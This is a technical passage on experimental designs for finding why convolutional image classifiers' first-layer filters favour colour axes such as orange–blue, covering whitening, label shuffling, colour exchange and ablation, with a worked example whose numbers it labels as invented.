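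Sanchez-Cesteros and colleagues ablated filters by colour selectivity in the last convolutional block rather than the first layer. They divided the filters of VGG16, DenseNet121 and ResNet50 into four groups by the greyscale-ratio index and switched off one group at a time. In the unmodified VGG16 and DenseNet121, the effect on accuracy ranged from a gain of 1 percentage point to a loss of 21. The effect tended to be larger for the more colour-selective groups, although the largest loss came from a group with a medium-low index. ResNet50 never lost more than 2 points. The groups contained different numbers of filters, and the study did not compare them with random groups of the same size. However, group size correlated only weakly with the change in accuracy, so size alone is an unlikely explanation.

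Ablating a colour direction tests a signal that many filters share. If u is a direction of length 1, such as orange–blue, the experimenter subtracts from each filter, at every position, the part of its weights that lies along u. For any pixel p,

$$\left(w - (w\cdot u)\,u\right)\cdot p = w\cdot\left(p - (p\cdot u)\,u\right)$$

The right-hand side is the original filter applied to an image without that colour axis. Removing the axis from every first-layer filter is therefore the same as removing it from the photographs, apart from a constant that the experimenter can restore by adjusting b, so the objection about unfamiliar input applies here too. Removing the axis from only some filters is a different intervention, because the others still pass it on.

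The control for removing a colour direction must change the image by the same amount as the removal does. Removing the orange–blue axis changes each pixel by a mean squared distance of 0.0162, according to Lucid's figures. Reducing contrast along the light–dark axis by about 27.5% produces the same change (0.275² × 0.2134 ≈ 0.016). If removing orange–blue lowers accuracy much more than this loss of contrast does, the network depends on that axis more than the size of the change alone would explain. Because a network may be unusually tolerant of or sensitive to changes in lightness, random directions in the space of whole patches, scaled to the same mean squared change, provide further controls that do not single out lightness.

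## Tests that separate the possible causes of a colour preference

No single test can distinguish between a display artefact, a statistics-driven preference, a task-driven preference and functional use. Reading the weights can expose an artefact within minutes but doesn't explain why the filter has those weights. Ablation measures how much a network depends on a filter, regardless of the filter's origin. The table gives each claim's prediction for seven tests. Unless a source is named, the designs, predictions and numbers in this section follow from the definitions and update rule given earlier, not from a publication.

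| Test | Display artefact | Statistics-driven preference | Task-driven preference | Functional use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with the raw weights | Weights do not point to the drawn colour | Weights point to it | Weights point to it | None |
| Redraw under other constraints and colour spaces | Some drawings differ from what the weights predict | Every drawing matches | Every drawing matches | None |
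| Untrained networks and new starting weights | Colour equally common without training | More common after training | More common after training | None |
| Random labels | Drawn colour remains | Preference remains | Preference weakens or disappears | None |
| Colour-whitened input | Drawn colour remains | Colour axis loses its lead, if covariance caused it | Axis keeps a lead with true labels only | None |
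| Colours exchanged between classes | Drawn colour remains | Preference remains | Preference weakens | None |
| Ablate the filter | None | None | None | Accuracy falls more than for matched filters |

The statistics-driven and task-driven columns differ only in the three tests that require retraining, which also take the most compute. Ablation needs no retraining, but it comes last because it addresses a separate question.

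### Weights, drawings and untrained networks

Comparing the drawn colour with the filter's channel sums leaves the network unchanged, so a mismatch points to the drawing or to a misread filter. Filters are easy to misread because batch normalisation multiplies each filter's output by a learned factor, and a negative factor turns an orange preference into a blue one. It is also safer to compare the numbers than pictures of the weights, which can mislead. Krizhevsky (2009), in *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*, notes that a purple region can indicate strong negative weights on green, because high red and blue with low green look purple.

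Redrawing keeps the weights fixed and changes the constraint or the colour space. The colour can change even when the preference is real, as with the earlier example filter, which came out orange, yellow or pale depending on the procedure. The experimenter should therefore calculate the expected colour for each procedure from the channel sums and compare each drawing with it. A ReLU can make a drawing differ from the expected colour even when the preference is real, by adding stripes or stopping the ascent, so the objective should use the response before the ReLU.

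*Feature Visualization* mentions that optimisation can produce a very negative example as well as a very positive one, and averaging the two provides a further check. For a linear filter with a fixed-length constraint, the two images lie at equal distances on either side of the starting grey, so their average is that grey. If the program doesn't de-normalise the images, the average has a tint. This check doesn't detect swapped colour channels, so the test with a familiar photograph is still necessary.

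Untrained networks show how much colour appears by chance. If the starting weights have no preferred direction, about 71% of filters have a larger hue part than light–dark part and would count as colour filters. The chance that a filter's channel sums lie within 20° of pure orange is (1 − cos 20°)/2, or 3%. InceptionV3's first layer has 32 filters, so it would contain about one such filter on average before training. Someone who picks out the layer's most orange filter will therefore often find one that could have arisen by chance.

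Uniformity within the filter is a better sign of training. The share of a filter's squared weights that belongs to a uniform colour is

$$\frac{\|W\|^2}{n\,\|w\|^2}$$

where W holds the channel sums, w holds all the weights and n is the number of positions. For a 3 by 3 filter, the share is 1 if every position has the same colour and averages 1/9 if the weights are random. A network's own starting weights are the best comparison, because a filter that hardly changed in training may keep its initial hue. Public models rarely include them.

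Repeating the training from new starting weights shows whether the colour recurs. Filters have no fixed order, so the experimenter should count how many in each layer lie near a given colour axis instead of matching filters by number. A colour that recurs in every trained network but not in untrained ones is learned, although either the photographs or the labels could be responsible.

### Retraining with random labels

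Shuffling the labels among the photographs keeps the images, architecture and class sizes the same but removes any real relation between image and label. Orange–blue filters should then become rare if they depend on the true labels, and stay as common as before if they don't. Published comparisons of energy profiles found only small differences, but they used small datasets and did not separate hue from pattern.

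A difference in colour preference between networks trained on true and random labels can be misleading, because networks usually need more steps to memorise random labels. The energy-profile formula gives an orange–blue weight 2.0 times the light–dark weight when the step size multiplied by the number of steps is 50. If the random-label network trains three times as long, this ratio rises to 3.3, and the ratio of green–magenta to light–dark rises from 1.3 to 3.3. The true labels would then seem to have suppressed colour, although only the length of training differed.

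It is better to compare the two networks when their grey patterns match than when their hue weights match, because matching the hue weights would hide the effect that the test is meant to measure. Nine of the 27 components of a 3 by 3 patch are roughly patterns of light and dark. The experimenter can save both networks' weights at regular intervals, find the moments at which their profiles on those nine components are most similar, and compare the other 18 components at those moments. This assumes that the labels affect grey patterns less than hue, which is reasonable for a question about colour but would fail if true labels strongly favoured edges.

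Both networks should also use the same optimiser, augmentation and penalty on large weights. Heavy augmentation can prevent a network from memorising random labels, and its filters then reflect a failed training run. Training on a subset of ImageNet makes memorisation easier, but the network with true labels should then train on the same subset.

### Retraining on colour-whitened photographs

Colour whitening makes the three colour axes equal in variance. It can be reversed exactly, so a whitened photograph contains as much information about its label as the original. If a network's preference for orange–blue depends on the covariance of the colours, training on whitened photographs should remove it.

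The transformation should be one 3 by 3 matrix applied to every pixel, because whitening whole images also removes the correlation between neighbouring pixels. In Krizhevsky's whitened images, edges remain but areas of fairly uniform colour become zero, which removes most of the signal that determines a filter's channel sums.

*Hebbian learning with gradients* computes one matrix from the whole training set and uses it in both training and testing, which also suits this test. Because the matrix is fixed, the principal axes can't swap places during training. They could in *Decorrelated Batch Normalization* (2018), which whitens inside the network and recalculates the covariance for each small batch, so it was critical to rotate the data back to the original axes.

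Many programs add a constant to the variances to keep weak directions from being magnified too much. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* scales this constant to the average variance, which for three colours gives

$$T = U\left(\Lambda + \epsilon\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Lambda}{3}\,I\right)^{-1/2}U^{\mathsf T}$$

With Lucid's figures, ε = 0.1 leaves variances of 0.96, 0.68 and 0.33 on the light–dark, orange–blue and green–magenta axes, so the colours would not be fully whitened. With ε = 0.01, the variances are 1.00, 0.95 and 0.83. The experimenter should measure the covariance after the transformation to check that it worked.

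Interpreting the filters requires a choice of coordinates. A filter w̃ trained on whitened pixels computes

$$\tilde w\cdot T(x-\mu) = (T\tilde w)\cdot(x-\mu)$$

so it is equivalent to the filter Tw̃ on ordinary pixels. With full whitening, T magnifies the weights on the three colour axes by 2.2, 7.9 and 16. An untrained network has about two thirds of its squared weight on hue in whitened coordinates but almost 99% after conversion, and about 80% on green–magenta alone. A researcher who converted the filters first could easily mistake this for a strong learned preference.

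Conversion also distorts task-driven filters. Suppose two classes differ by 0.10 along the light–dark axis and 0.05 along the orange–blue axis, and the network's weights start at zero. In ordinary training, the first update gives light–dark twice the weight of orange–blue. In whitened training with the same photographs and labels, the first update gives orange–blue 1.8 times the weight of light–dark in whitened coordinates, and 6.6 times after conversion.

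The fairest test therefore compares each network with its own untrained version, in the coordinates of its training input. Untrained filters have no preferred colour direction in those coordinates, so clustering along an axis must come from training. Converted filters are useful for showing which colour a filter prefers in an ordinary photograph, but not for counting preferences.

Whitening equalises variances and removes correlations, but the whitened colours can still have rare saturated hues, uneven tails or a spread that depends on lightness. A network could learn a colour axis from any of these. Training on whitened images with random labels as well can test for this. A cluster that appears with both true and random labels comes from the remaining statistics of the images, while one that appears only with true labels depends on the task.

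Other side effects are harder to remove. Colour usually varies more smoothly than lightness, so even after pixel whitening a patch of uniform orange may be more common than a patch of uniform brightness. Whitening also amplifies the variance of noise 56 times as much along the green–magenta axis as along the light–dark axis. Adding artificial noise of the same size to ordinary photographs would show how much this noise matters.

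No published study seems to have retrained an ImageNet classifier on colour-whitened photographs and then compared the hues of its first-layer filters. In the closest comparison, Krizhevsky's report describes training restricted Boltzmann machines, which model the distribution of images without labels, on whitened patches of 8 by 8 pixels. The networks learned coarse colour filters and fine black-and-white filters. Labels and pairwise correlations can't explain this division, because the training used no labels and whitening had removed the correlations.

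However, the preprocessing might explain it. Krizhevsky also deleted the 1,000 weakest of the 3,072 components of each image. These probably included much of the fine colour detail, so the model had little from which to learn fine colour filters. Another model, trained on unwhitened images, learned larger edge filters than its counterpart trained on whitened ones. Krizhevsky suggests that one green pixel in a whitened image can represent a whole green region in the original. Whitening can therefore change a filter's size as well as its colour.

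*Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models* (2021) retrained a classifier, VGG-19, on whitened CIFAR-10 images and measured whether ten networks learned the examples in the same order. Whitening halved this agreement at the start of training but reduced it much less over the whole run. If filter colours behave similarly, testing only the finished networks could miss most of the effect, which is another reason to save weights from early in training.

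### Exchanging colours between classes

The colour-exchange test keeps the true labels and the overall colour statistics but removes the relation between them. Each photograph receives the colours of a donor from a different, randomly chosen class and keeps its own pattern of light and dark. Let h be the two hue coordinates of a pixel in photograph A, and let m and C be the mean and the 2 by 2 covariance of those coordinates within a photograph. With donor B, the new coordinates are

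$$h' = m_B + s\,C_B^{1/2}\,C_A^{-1/2}\,(h-m_A)$$

where s is 1 or −1, chosen at random for each photograph. The last factor gives the hue variation of A, C_A^(−1/2) whitens it, and C_B^(1/2) gives it the spread of B.

After the exchange, photograph A has the hue mean and covariance of B. If every photograph is a donor exactly once, the dataset keeps the same collection of means and covariances, so its overall hue covariance does not change. Lightness and hue are uncorrelated along the colour axes of the original dataset, and choosing donors and signs at random keeps them uncorrelated on average.

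The random sign is necessary because shifting only the average colour would leave a banana yellower than its background. Reversing the sign in half the photographs makes this contrast unreliable as a cue without moving the edges.

Each photograph must keep the same donor throughout training. If the program chose a new donor every time, even a statistics-driven preference could fade, as the channel-shuffling experiment suggests. A fixed donor leaves the same kind of chance correlations that random labels do. Colour exchange has the advantage of keeping the link between shape and label, so the network still learns to recognise objects at a fairly normal speed.

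The exchange can damage texture. If a nearly grey photograph has a hue spread of 0.01 and its donor has a spread of 0.08, the formula magnifies compression blocks and sensor noise eightfold. Completely grey photographs must be left out because they have no hue to rescale. The exchange can also produce colours outside the displayable range, such as (1.15, 0.95, 0.75) for a near-white pixel. Clipping these values would change the pixel's lightness, but the program can keep them because a network accepts values above 1.

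A control dataset can separate the effect of image damage from the effect of losing the colour–label relation. It takes donors from the same class and omits the sign reversal, so bananas remain mostly yellow but the images have similar artefacts. If colour filters become equally rare with both datasets, the editing is probably responsible. If they become rarer only when the donors come from other classes, the relation between colour and label matters. Photographs of one class tend to have similar colour spreads, so the control images may be slightly less damaged. The experimenter should therefore compare the magnification factors of the two datasets.

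Pasting the complete hue pattern of one photograph onto the light–dark pattern of another is simpler and preserves the hues exactly, but it puts colour edges where there are no objects. A filter that combines an orange–blue edge with a light–dark edge would then lose most of its input for reasons unrelated to the labels.

No published study seems to have exchanged colours between classes and examined the first-layer filters. The channel shuffling by Harris and colleagues comes closest, but it changes the overall colour distribution. Stylized ImageNet, described earlier, changes texture as well as colour. In medical imaging, *Strategies for Training Stain Invariant CNNs* (2018) gives patches of stained tissue the colour profile of another staining, and keeps the tissue's structure by separating the amount of stain from its colour. However, it picks the staining at random during training, because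 the aim is a network that works with any stain.

### Why swapping red and blue is a weak control

Swapping the red and blue channels is not very useful for finding the cause of a preference, although it is easy and produces striking pictures. Like the display fault described earlier, the swap reverses the sign of the orange–blue axis and leaves the other two axes almost unchanged. It changes no entry in Lucid's colour covariance by more than 8%.

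Covariance does not depend on the sign of a colour axis, so the swapped photographs have nearly the same colour axes with the same variances. A network trained on them should develop the same mixture of orange and blue filters, even if each filter reverses. A task-driven preference also reverses, because the labels now depend on the reversed colours. Both explanations therefore predict the same result from the swap. A photographic negative has the same problem, since it reverses all three axes and leaves the covariance unchanged.

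The swap also only partly tests whether a trained network uses colour. Green and magenta objects keep their colours, so a network that relied mainly on that contrast would hardly be affected. Singh and colleagues cyclically shifted all three channels by one place, which changes both hue axes. By their measure, this shift changed the pixel distribution of one dataset only a third as much as photographic negatives did.

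Based on Lucid's figures, cyclically permuting the RGB channels lowers the variance along the orange–blue axis from 0.016 to 0.007 and raises the variance along the green–magenta axis from 0.004 to 0.013. Retraining on the permuted images would show whether the preferred axis follows the photographs or stays tied to the RGB coordinates. However, like any rotation of colour space, the permutation preserves the relation between colours and labels in rotated form, so this test can't replace the one that exchanges colours between classes.

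### A worked diagnosis

All measurements in this example are invented. A network has 32 first-layer filters of 3 by 3 pixels, and the optimised image for one of them is orange, (1.00, 0.58, 0.08). The filter's channel sums are 0.6, 0.1 and −0.5, a direction 9° from pure orange. These sums predict the observed orange under a fixed-length constraint, pure yellow under clipping, and a pale tan, (1.00, 0.81, 0.59), in decorrelated coordinates. The redrawn images have these colours, and the average of the positive and negative images is grey. The hue therefore comes from the weights, although its saturation depends on how the image is drawn.

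A uniform colour accounts for 70% of this filter's squared weights, compared with an average of 11% for random weights, so the filter probably didn't arise by chance. The researcher then trains ten networks under each of six conditions and counts the filters within 20° of either end of the orange–blue axis.

| Condition | Average number of filters near the axis (invented) |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.9 |
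| True labels | 6.2 |
| Random labels, same training stage | 5.6 |
| Whitened colours, true labels | 2.3 |
| Whitened colours, random labels | 2.0 |
| Colours exchanged between classes | 5.4 |
| Colours exchanged within classes | 5.7 |

The counts vary between networks with a standard deviation of about 1.5, so the standard error of a difference between two conditions is about 0.7. Random labels lower the count by 0.6, and exchanging colours between classes instead of within them lowers it by 0.3, but neither difference is distinguishable from chance. Whitening removes nearly all of the excess over untrained networks. The preference for this axis therefore comes mainly from the image statistics, and the likely cause is the covariance of the colours. The standard errors are too large to rule out a small contribution from the labels.

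The result applies to the layer's preference for the orange-blue axis. Orange and blue filters are equally common in the invented networks, so nothing in the photographs or labels explains why this filter is orange rather than blue. Its starting weights probably determined its colour.

The researcher then tests whether the original network, which classifies 77.0% of test images correctly, uses the orange filter's output. Replacing that output with the filter's output for another image lowers accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. Doing the same to each of eight greyscale filters with matching variance and outgoing weight lowers accuracy by 0.2 to 0.6 points. Removing only the hue part of the orange filter's weights lowers accuracy by 1.1 points, so most of the 1.4-point loss comes from the filter's colour signal.

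Here the filter's colour axis is statistics-driven, and the classifier also depends on the filter. The later layers learned from true labels, so they could use any difference between orange and blue that helped to recognise a fox or an orange. Their use of the signal does not mean that it developed for that purpose. Even if another network were accurate with random first-layer filters, removing this network's orange filter could still reduce its accuracy, because its later layers have adapted to the filters it has.

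If exchanging colours between classes had left 2.2 filters near the axis and exchanging them within classes had left 5.7, the diagnosis would have been a mainly task-driven preference, even with the same losses from ablation. A count of about 4 would have suggested that both the photographs and the labels contribute. Their contributions still could not be expressed as two separate percentages, because the labels may strengthen an axis only when the photographs already vary along it.
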